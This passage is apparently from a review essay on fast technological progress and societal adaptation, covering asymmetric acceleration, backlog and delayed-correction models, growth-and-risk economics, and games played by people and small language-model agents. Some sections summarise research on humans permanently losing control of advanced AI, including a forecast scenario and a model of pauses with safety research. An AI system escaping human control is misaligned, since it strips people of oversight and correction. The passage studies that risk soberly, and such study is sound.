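They illustrate this by imagining everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, takes 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

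If everything sped up equally, though, history would take the same course. Kennedy would think ten times faster too, so his 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore change the story so that only technology speeds up relative to people. The inventions of 1925 to 2025 still arrive over a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is about a tenth of a normal waking day, so people have about a tenth as much time to think about each invention. They call this kind of mismatch asymmetric acceleration.

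The short waking day illustrates the problem better than the missile crisis does. If people keep thinking at their old pace, two governments that need thirteen days to negotiate will still take thirteen days, unless machines force them to act faster. But they will face more problems each year. A president elected for four years would have to deal with forty years' worth of new weapons, industries and legal questions, with no more hours in the day than presidents have now. Each question would get less attention, and governments would often learn from one mistake too late to prevent the next.

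Institutions also have their own timetables. The American drug regulator, the FDA, met to consider the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be partly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. They also expect research to speed up unevenly. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would advance fastest, because researchers in those fields can make progress by reasoning or running simulations, while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments. This could be dangerous if a fast field produced harms whose remedies depended on a slow one. For example, an AI system might find a flaw in hospital software in an afternoon, while the hospitals took years to replace their old computers.

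It is uncertain whether progress will become so fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI could keep accelerating its own development without more researchers or computers. They estimate that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

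Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate of the actual figure on this report, though they think fourfold is very likely too high. Claude's score rose by 16 points between a model released in February 2025 and the later Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain comes to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say that the return has been increasing, so a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario also doesn't strictly need such an acceleration, because companies are still adding computers.

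If such an acceleration came, Cunningham and colleagues think adjustment would plausibly be harder the faster it had to happen. When an industry shrinks over thirty years, many of its workers can stay until they retire, but if it shrinks over three, most of them have to find other work. They mention the sudden growth of Chinese imports as a possible precedent. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind, and political elites might temporarily gain power and use it to capture institutions. But these are brief remarks near the end of a paper about AI research, and the authors don't derive them from their model.

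One reply is that the short waking day exaggerates the pressure from most new technologies if people adopt them as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. New weapons are an exception, because a small group can use them without waiting for anyone else.

Another reply is that AI could also speed up deliberation. An official could ask a system to summarise a thousand pages of evidence, or to look for loopholes in a draft law. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent advisers might help significantly. They recommend building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions now, so that people already rely on them when progress accelerates. But they think human brains and institutional schedules would still hold back good decisions, and some dangers would arrive before trustworthy superintelligent advisers did. Societies also learn by trying policies and watching the results, sometimes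 over decades, and nobody can check an adviser's prediction of those results until they happen.

AI can therefore shorten the parts of a delay that consist of reading, calculating and drafting. It does less to shorten the parts that exist so that people can object. A 15-day notice period, for example, lasts 15 days however quickly the notice is written. A government could respond faster by letting AI systems decide as well as advise, but its citizens would lose much of their say, and officials who could no longer follow the reasoning would find it harder to notice mistakes.

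MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that such rapid progress could also bring longer healthy lives and great wealth, and they don't claim it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. They conclude that people should prepare for it, for instance by settling how to share power and by designing laws for new areas of government while there is still time for ordinary politics.

### Conflict over values and power

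In the paper that Hanson commented on in 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon feared that AI systems with greater abilities than humans might destroy what people value without intending to. Hanson thinks the problem has little to do with AI. Human capacities have grown at an increasing rate, with the biggest jumps when humans, farming and industry arrived. Values have changed too, and faster when capacities did. Since people live at least as long as they used to, each person now sees more of both kinds of change. Older people therefore share the world with younger ones who have more power than they do and values they dislike. To make the point, Hanson quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning with "descendants" in place of the machines.

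Suppose values shift by the same amount every year, and people keep the values they grew up with. A grandmother and grandchild born fifty years apart would differ ten times as much as siblings born five years apart. If values began to shift ten times faster, the siblings would differ as much as the grandmother and grandchild do today. In reality, people change their minds as they grow older, so the gap between generations would be smaller.

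Hanson's argument is also weaker if acceleration is asymmetric. If people keep learning and thinking at their old pace, their values may also change at roughly the old pace, however fast technology advances. Siblings would still mostly agree. The gap would grow instead between people and AI systems, or perhaps between people who let AI systems shape their opinions and people who don't.

The blogger who republished Hanson's comment doubts that AI systems are like descendants. Calling a computer virus our child gives us no reason to treat it as one, and anyone who wants to treat AI systems as descendants has to show that they resemble children in the ways that matter. A reader added that one generation of humans has rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate the one before. This is a serious objection to treating conflict with AI as another conflict between generations, because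 parents and children usually quarrel over religion, money or whom to marry, not over whether either should live.

Hanson objected most to the remedy Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed, which was to slow progress until someone knew how to build AI with stable and desirable values. He called this "value totalitarianism", a label they would surely reject. He pointed out that all the teams building AI would have to agree on good values, or else the first to succeed would have to stop the others. He doubted this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would require, though he agreed it was one of the responses people should consider. Preventing the conflict completely would therefore mean accepting something close to lock-in.

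Rapid change can also turn small differences between rivals into large ones. If one company is six months behind another and progress is slow, its products are nearly as good. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same six-month lag equals five years of progress at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues worry that slight differences in technical skill could create large gaps in power between AI companies or between countries.

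In 1998, Vinge imagined how a race under these conditions might end. Two states both believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race narrows to "final hours where very big chances are taken". This can happen without either state being stupid or wicked, just as clever drivers can jam a short cut. Vinge thought even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably do little to slow technological progress, but he called a sudden leap to superintelligence during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer, though he expected a very fast one.

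People may also refuse to accept changes to their lives. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it is technically possible. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have dropped projects worth $85 billion over three years. They also note that the Trump administration, which had largely left AI companies alone, responded to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with new policies.

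This kind of backlash makes a society less stable in one respect, because investors and builders can no longer rely on their plans. But it can also be a form of adaptation if it gives people time to deal with a harm before it grows. Vinge's objection to prohibition also applies here, since a cancelled project may move to another country. Opponents also have the most influence over things they can see. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, but once it is running, its owner can install a more capable AI model overnight without the neighbours' approval.

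## Mathematical models of speed, delay and risk

Crawford expects societies to respond faster as technology speeds up, while MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that problems will speed up more than responses do. Neither side calculates how much faster responses would have to become. Simple models can do this and also show when a faster or stronger response makes matters worse.

### A backlog of open problems

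Suppose, purely as an illustration, that new technologies cause ten serious problems a year and that each takes 20 years to solve. Everything that went wrong in the last 20 years is then still unsolved, so there are 200 open problems at any time. The general rule is:

open problems = arrival rate × response time

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the number of open problems, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive each year, and W is the average number of years each one stays open. The operations researcher John Little proved it in 1961. It holds for almost any queue, including shoppers at a till, provided that as many leave the queue as join it in the long run.

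If technology speeds up fourfold, 40 problems arrive each year. In Crawford's hopeful case, the response time falls from 20 years to five, so there are still 200 open problems (40 × 5).

But perhaps ten of the original 20 years can't be shortened, because they consist of elections, public hearings and waiting to see whether people who breathed in a dust fall ill. The other ten shrink to two and a half, so the response time is 12.5 years and the backlog grows to 500.

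If everything speeds up by a factor s except F fixed years, the backlog in this example is 10Fs + 10(20 − F). With a tenfold speed-up, the backlog is 1,100 if ten years are fixed, but only 290 if one year is. The danger of asymmetric acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much of the response time is fixed, and a society can gain a lot by shortening even a part that looks small.

In Crawford's comparison of match factories with radium paint, the response time fell, but the backlog would still grow if the arrival rate of new poisons of that kind rose by more than about 46%. Two cases can't establish the average response time, though.

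Under Little's law, a hole in the ozone layer and a faulty toaster each count as one problem. The law also assumes a steady queue, so it doesn't apply when problems arrive faster than a society can settle them. If courts and legislatures can settle only 30 problems a year and 40 arrive, the queue grows by ten every year. Response times then rise because each new problem joins a longer queue, as in a hospital that takes in more patients than it can treat. Greater intelligence could help by increasing the number of problems a society can settle each year, provided it doesn't increase the number of new ones by more.

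### Corrections that arrive late

The backlog model assumes that every remedy works. A remedy can also overshoot, especially if the people applying it have old information. Imagine a caretaker who heats a school hall. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the hall is too warm at hour t. Each hour, the caretaker adjusts the heating so that the temperature falls by k times the excess he reads on the thermometer. If the thermometer is up to date, then:

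x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

With k = 1, he removes the whole error in an hour. With any k between 0 and 2, the error dies away eventually, even if he overshoots a little at first. But if the thermometer shows the temperature of an hour ago, the equation becomes:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The error now shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens with k = 1.2 if the hall suddenly becomes 10 degrees too warm. Negative numbers mean the hall is too cold.

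| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer up to date | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Thermometer an hour late | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

The caretaker does nothing at first, because the late thermometer still shows the old, comfortable temperature. In the next hour he lowers the temperature by 12 degrees, which makes the hall slightly too cold. But the thermometer still shows the hall as 10 degrees too warm, so he lowers it by another 12. By hour 9 the hall is more than 25 degrees too cold, and the temperature swings keep growing.

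The limit of 1 comes from trying solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above a quarter, the solutions oscillate, and the swings change in size by a factor of √k each hour. At k = 1.2 they grow by almost 10% an hour. At k = 1, which would be perfect with an up-to-date thermometer, they continue forever at the same size. With the late thermometer, the caretaker does much better with k = 0.25, which cuts the error from 10 degrees to about 2 in five hours.

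The older the information, the weaker the corrections have to be. If the thermometer is two hours late, k has to stay below about 0.62, and if it is ten hours late, below 0.15. A government whose statistics take a year to collect could face a similar limit. If technology changes ten times as fast, a year-old report is as out of date as a ten-year-old one was before. Reacting more forcefully to make up for the delay could then make the swings worse. Getting the information sooner would be safer, because it also allows a stronger response.

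A more intelligent caretaker than the one in the model would remember that he had already turned the heating down and wait for the effect. Intelligence can therefore make up for some of the delay by predicting what the thermometer doesn't yet show. This works well in a hall he has heated for years, but less well in a new building. Governments facing a new technology are usually like the caretaker in the new building. The equation also leaves out the limits of real institutions, which would stop the swings from growing at some point, just as a boiler can only get so hot. The model describes a society failing to stay steady, and it doesn't imply that the society would collapse.

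### Being in danger and moving through it

The effect of faster progress on the chance of a catastrophe depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from making a change, such as switching on a new kind of machine. Leaving a dangerous condition sooner reduces state risk, just as running reduces the danger of crossing a field under gunfire. Transition risk is more like the danger of crossing a minefield, which running twice as fast doesn't halve.

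Both kinds can be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over the years gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of survival is e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a year for 50 years gives H = 0.5 and a 61% chance of survival. The chance is above 50% because each year's risk applies only if the society has survived the earlier years.

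Imagine a society that needs 50 units of technological progress to reach a condition in which it is safe for good. If it makes g units a year, the journey takes 50/g years. Let the state hazard be 1% a year, which amounts to 0.01/g for each unit of progress. Let each unit also carry a transition hazard of 0.0025g, which rises with speed because hurried people test less and notice fewer mistakes. Then:

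H = 50(0.01/g + 0.0025g)

The table gives the result for several speeds. The last column shows the result if each unit carried a fixed transition hazard of 0.005 at every speed. All the numbers are invented.

| Speed g | Years taken | H from state risk | H from transition risk | Survival | Survival with a fixed hazard per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 54% | 47% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 61% |
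| 4 | 12.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 54% | 69% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 27% | 74% |

If haste makes each step more dangerous, there is a best speed (2 in this example), and going at half that speed is as bad as going at double. If haste doesn't make steps more dangerous, the society should hurry, because it can only change how long it spends in danger. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore disagree only about how much danger haste adds to each step.

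The best speed also depends on how dangerous the present is. It falls from 2 to about 0.6 if the state hazard is 0.1% a year instead of 1%. Bostrom thought the present state risk was fairly low, and that a ten-year delay would therefore add little danger and might leave people better prepared for the big steps ahead. Someone who expects a nuclear war within decades would consider the same delay much more dangerous.

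### A society that can pay for safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have developed a much fuller model of these effects over several years. In an early version, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), the danger first rises as a society gets richer and later falls. He suggested that people might be living in a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In a 2019 draft, he had warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and extra research soon produced less and less.

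A December 2024 version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), begins with a model that has no policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level once. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it can't increase the total danger. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does fall, faster progress gets people to safety sooner, although the hazard may rise at first. Bostrom made the same point informally in 2014.

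Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the risk of stagnation by imagining that the world returns to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the last century again. If they kept being sent back, one of the replays would presumably end in disaster. This shows that permanent stagnation is unsafe, but it gives little reason to oppose a short pause. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance of it happening within a decade is about 1%.

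They then add a choice between consumption and safety. Their hazard function is:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ (delta) is the hazard rate, and δ̄ is a constant that scales it. A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. The policy choice x is the share of A that they do consume, so consumption is C = Ax. When x is below 1, people give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or buying equipment to detect epidemics.

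With α = 1 and β = 2, the values used in a simulation, doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. So if technology doubles and people keep their old standard of living, using all the gains for safety, the hazard halves. It falls in this case only if β is greater than α. The model also requires β to be greater than 1, which means that the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most.

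A planner chooses x to give people the best future on average, counting later years for less than earlier ones. While people are poor, the planner sets x = 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they become richer, they value safety more relative to extra consumption, as in the models Clancy described. Eventually the planner reduces x fast enough for the hazard to fall. Plotted over time, the hazard forms an upside-down U, which economists call a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

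Long-run survival depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and no amount of consumption can raise well-being past a certain ceiling. The hazard falls fast enough to leave any chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. At 1 or below, the planner always has enough reason to keep consuming, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

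Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5 and 2% annual growth in technology. They set the hazard at about 0.1% a year today and choose the other numbers so that it peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is then about 65%. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Following the curve also requires large sacrifices of consumption. With their numbers, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. After a century, the share of output that people consume would be less than a third of what it was at the start. Clancy found that rich countries spend more on safety than they used to, but this commitment would be much larger and would have to continue for centuries.

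### When speed itself is dangerous

That simulation includes only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also examine transition risk by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1 and nobody changes policy, speed has no effect on the total risk, as in Russian roulette, where the number of shots matters but the time between them doesn't. Faster progress is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1. The invented example with a best speed of 2 has ζ = 2.

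Under optimal policy, ζ can be well above 1 before a brief acceleration increases the total risk, because the planner takes more precautions when progress is faster. But the paper acknowledges that its model exaggerates this effect by assuming that one sacrifice protects against many experiments at once. That is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

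Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two risks in the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude that the speed of progress with the least total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below that speed, faster progress raises both consumption and the chance of survival. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter for business readers, quotes their explanation that the safest speed can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. That speed remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

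The model doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that danger must be "outrun" and that executives shouldn't slow down. In the invented example, the safest speed is 2, and a society moving at 10 would more than double its chance of survival by slowing to 2. The model shows that stopping forever is wrong, but someone would have to measure the two risks to know whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast.

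The result also depends on protective policies and tools speeding up along with technology. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which changing only this assumption reverses their main result. In this case of asymmetric acceleration, the danger grows with technology, while protection improves at a pace that depends only on calendar time. The total risk is finite if technology grows slowly enough, but with somewhat faster growth it becomes infinite and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

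Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other large assumption is a planner who acts for the whole world and always makes the right sacrifice. They say that slowing technology could reduce the total risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a reason to think that such a failure is already happening with AI. In their model, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low chance that AI causes human extinction, and they judge present spending on AI safety far too small. They also argue that firms that want people to keep making decisions may have to hand those decisions to AI because their competitors do, a pressure that a planner for the whole world would not face.

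### Does technology or consumption cause the danger?

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the curve would bend down at all. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argued against the claim that preventing human extinction matters overwhelmingly more than anything else. That claim depends on the danger being temporary, because if humanity faces the same danger every century, it probably won't have a long future even if it survives this one. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's work, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for a temporary danger but found it unconvincing.

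Thorstad objected that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows as people become better at making and distributing biological materials, whether or not they consume more. Consuming less therefore won't necessarily remove the danger. He also doubted that more work on safety would be enough. People could develop ways to deflect asteroids, but miners and armies would probably use them too, and that might make an asteroid strike more likely.

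*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, part of a series of commentaries on the 2020 model, defends linking the danger to production. An idea doesn't hurt anyone until somebody builds the thing it describes, so a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and be safe as long as it never made any. This argument works better for weapons that require a large industry than for a virus that a few people could make in a small laboratory. Once the knowledge is public, a society can reduce its own production without much affecting what such a group makes.

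The 2024 version answers the first objection in part. Technology now enters the hazard function directly, so the danger rises with A even if people consume the same share as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this makes the model robust to Thorstad's criticism. But because x = C/A, the same function can also be written as:

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β

In this form of the model, β is greater than α, so better technology makes people safer as long as consumption stays the same. This amounts to assuming that giving up the gains from new technology always provides more than enough protection against it. Thorstad doubted a similar assumption about safety work. If β is no greater than α, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

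They accept his remaining objection, that real societies may not follow the best policy, as a limitation. So the newer version shows that a technology-driven danger could rise and then fall. It doesn't show that the dangers people actually face can be reduced with sacrifices they would accept. Algebra alone can't show that, because it depends on facts about viruses, weapons and governments.

### More time or more competence

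A pause is more useful if people learn something during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this effect in a model of the period when AI systems take over AI research. He adds the hazard of running the current AI model (state risk) to the hazard of advancing to a stronger one (transition risk), then multiplies the total by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each month of safety research therefore reduces all later hazards. Without this factor, slowing down would add state risk and leave transition risk unchanged.

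Gan takes his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Gan calculates that a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing, reduces that chance to 40%. The pause adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard because the early models are not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained removes almost two-thirds of the later hazard.

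These figures don't show that a real pause would work so well. Gan adjusted the productivity of safety research until the model gave 40%, the figure the AI Futures Project had suggested for a system of government limits on each company's risk. As he says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. Other forecasters also put the danger far below 75%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. The model is more useful for showing how much a pause depends on the productivity of safety research. If that productivity is less than about 57% of what Gan assumed, no policy can keep the danger under his chosen limit without delaying development by more than a year.

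More time is only one of the things that help a society prepare. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether making people smarter would be good for survival, given that it would probably speed up technology and leave fewer years to get ready. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse after him, he thought the important question was which processes speed up relative to others.

Bostrom's answer depended on how people learn to deal with the danger. If they need historical experience, having fewer years before the danger arrives could be fatal. If a new weapon gave every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity, for example, countries might need generations of trade and diplomacy, or some frightening smaller wars, to give up fighting. Cleverer people might not learn this much faster, so greater intelligence would mostly bring the weapon sooner. Bostrom thought controlling superintelligent machines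 was different, because people can't practise on them before they exist and must rely on foresight and theory. The amount of good thinking people have done by then might therefore matter more than the number of years they took.

Competence can help where extra time doesn't. A soldier who can't tell where the mines are in a minefield is no safer walking slowly, but a mine detector would help. In the invented example with a fixed hazard per unit of progress, slowing from a speed of 2 to 1 reduces the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. Keeping the speed at 2 and halving the hazard of each step raises the chance from 61% to 69%.

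If haste does make steps more dangerous, extra intelligence has both effects. Suppose it doubles the speed of progress from 2 to 4. With no gain in competence, survival falls from 61% to 54%. If people also become careful enough to halve the transition hazard at any given speed, survival rises to 69%. It stays at 61% if competence reduces that hazard by a quarter. A safety engineer who becomes twice as productive might easily achieve more than that reduction, but an inventor who becomes twice as productive without getting better at spotting mistakes would not achieve it.

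## Experiments with groups of people and groups of AI agents

The mathematical models had to assume how intelligence affects behaviour, for example whether it makes people more careful or only faster. Experiments can test these assumptions on a small scale. Researchers fix the rules and rewards of a game, vary the players, and record how well the group does.

### Cooperation among people sorted by test score

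Much of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students play it for money. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, so two players who think only of that round both defect and get 25 each instead of 48.

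Repetition changes this, because a player can stop cooperating with a partner who defects. In the main version, each pair had a 75% chance of playing another round after each one, which makes four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect. If you cooperate too, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect from the start, you get 50 once and then 25 in each of the other three rounds, or 125 in total. If your partner always defects, you get 13 points fewer by cooperating in the first round than by defecting. On these figures, you can expect a higher score if you begin by cooperating, as long as you think there is at least a 16% chance that your partner will do the same.

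The researchers gave the students a test of abstract reasoning, Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. Two days later, the high scorers and low scorers played in separate sessions, with a new partner for each repeated game. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had grouped them, and when about 100 were asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence. The whole study, including other games and other ways of grouping people, had 792 participants.

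Both groups cooperated at about the same rate in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. Because the high scorers hadn't been more cooperative at the start, Proto and colleagues looked for the cause in how the two groups responded to experience.

They traced the difference between the groups mainly to small mistakes. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were somewhat more likely to defect, which gained them two points but usually lost them far more later. Psychologists call it goal neglect when someone knows a rule but fails to apply it. Because a single lapse provokes retaliation, groups with slightly different error rates can behave very differently after thirty or forty games. By the last five games, about 87% of the high scorers were using strategies that cooperate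 but punish defection, and 4% always defected. Among the low scorers, the figures were 53% and 44%.

The gap depended on how likely the game was to continue. When the chance of another round was only 50%, most groups of both kinds cooperated little. A pair then plays two rounds on average, and by the same calculation as before, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 38% likely to reciprocate. In one of the four high-scoring sessions, however, cooperation rose over time. Proto and colleagues leave out that session when they describe the two groups as similar, so the evidence that the groups behave alike in the shorter game is weaker than the evidence for the gap in the longer one.

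The stag hunt also showed no clear gap between the two groups. In this game, two players earn 48 each by hunting a stag together, while a player who hunts a hare is sure of 25. Once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by switching, and both groups soon hunted it nearly all the time. In the battle of the sexes, players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple choosing between two films. The high scorers learned to take turns more often, but the two groups earned about the same. Intelligence therefore helped most where players had to turn down a small gain now to keep a larger one later. Many real agreements have this form, such as a fishing quota that any boat could profit from breaking this week.

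In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among both groups. Sessions with only low scorers had a cooperation rate about 14 percentage points lower than the mixed sessions, and their players earned about 3.5 points less per round. Sessions with only high scorers did not do measurably better than the mixed ones. Proto and colleagues suggest that the high scorers taught the others to cooperate, partly by punishing defection more consistently.

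This benefit may depend on people not knowing who is more intelligent. In a later experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of the battle of the sexes, they also tried to force the outcome they preferred, which disrupted coordination. Intelligence can therefore help players keep an agreement, but it can also help them press an advantage when they know they have one.

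Proto and colleagues also grouped people by personality. More agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and altruistic, cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference largely disappeared with experience. More conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious about being cheated. The fading effect of agreeableness counts somewhat against Persson and Savulescu's hope that greater altruism would make people less dangerous to others. However, the participants had no power to harm millions of people, and a game played for about £20 may not bring out the motives that worry Persson and Savulescu.

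All the players were students, mostly at one British university, so even the "low" group probably scored above the national average. The game is also designed so that cooperation benefits both players, and it leaves out anyone else their cooperation might harm. A price agreement between two companies has the same structure, but their customers would prefer the companies to break it.

### Bubbles in experimental markets

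Individual cleverness could also help or harm the group in markets. In a typical experiment, traders receive money and shares, and each share pays a dividend for a fixed number of rounds. If a share pays an average of ten cents a round for 15 rounds and is then worthless, it is worth about $1.50 at the start and 80 cents with eight rounds left. This value is easy to calculate, but since a well-known 1988 experiment by Vernon Smith and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly seen prices climb far above it and then crash.

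Traders might pay too much because they are confused, or because they hope to sell to someone more confused. In *Cognitive bubbles*, Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech (2015) measured people's cognitive sophistication with a set of tasks, then ran separate markets for low and high scorers. The usual bubbles and crashes appeared in the low scorers' markets but not in the high scorers' markets.

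In their 2015 working paper, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues concluded that confusion causes the usual laboratory bubbles, and so doubted how much such experiments reveal about markets outside the laboratory. In its abstract, the published version of *Cognitive bubbles* concludes more positively that traders' sophistication strongly affects how well prices reflect value. Both conclusions fit the same data. A declining dividend hardly confuses professional traders, but a real share has no known final date or printed table of dividends, so even the cleverest trader has to guess its value.

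Separating the groups also removes one reason for a sophisticated trader to join a bubble. In a mixed market, a trader who sees that a price is absurd may still buy, planning to sell before the others do. That plan makes less sense when all the traders are sophisticated, because nobody expects to find a naive buyer. The experiment shows that a market of sophisticated people can be steadier than one of unsophisticated people, but not that adding a few sophisticated people to an ordinary market would calm it.

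### AI agents competing for a limited resource

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, thinks experiments with AI agents (programs that make decisions on their own) can come close to rerunning a human society with its culture removed, which nobody can do with a real one. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson had seven agents compete for a shared resource and changed their characteristics one at a time.

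The task is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. People enjoy a bar if it isn't too full, and each has to decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. In Johnson's version, the bar could be a wireless channel in a hospital or a set of chargers for electric cars. In each round, an agent either asks for one unit or holds back. If there are enough units for everyone who asks, those who asked score a point and the rest lose one. If too many ask, the scores are reversed.

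Each agent runs a small language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. The model sees how many agents asked in recent rounds as a row of digits, such as "3,1,2,4", and estimates the probability of each possible next digit. From these, the software that runs the experiment works out q, the model's estimate of the chance that demand will stay within capacity. The agent itself never learns the capacity. It also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, which determines whether it follows the forecast or goes against it:

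chance of asking = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

An agent with p = 1 makes a request whenever its model predicts that there will be room, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite, perhaps like a driver who avoids the road recommended in the traffic report.

Johnson varied whether the agents ran the same model or different ones ("nature"), whether they adjusted p after seeing their results ("nurture"), and whether they also sensed each other's dispositions and formed groups, which he calls tribes ("culture"). He also varied scarcity, the number of units C for the N agents. He measured overload as the share of rounds in which more than C agents asked. For each value of C from one to six, he ran the three more complex kinds of population 20 times for 500 rounds, and he calculated the results for the two simpler kinds.

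When the resource was scarce, the simplest agents caused the least overload. Identical agents that could learn caused the most, because they tended to move together. Learning agents with different models also caused a lot of overload, though somewhat less if they formed tribes. When the resource was plentiful, these diverse learning agents had almost no overload, and forming tribes made it slightly worse. Johnson found that this ranking changed where capacity was about half the number of agents (C/N ≈ 0.5), in groups of seven, 11 and 15 agents. With 15, forming tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points when C/N was 0.67.

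### Seven cars and two chargers

Johnson gives the example of a city with seven electric cars. If there are two chargers (C/N = 0.29), he recommends identical, cheap software. If there are five (0.71), he thinks the city should pay for diverse models that learn.

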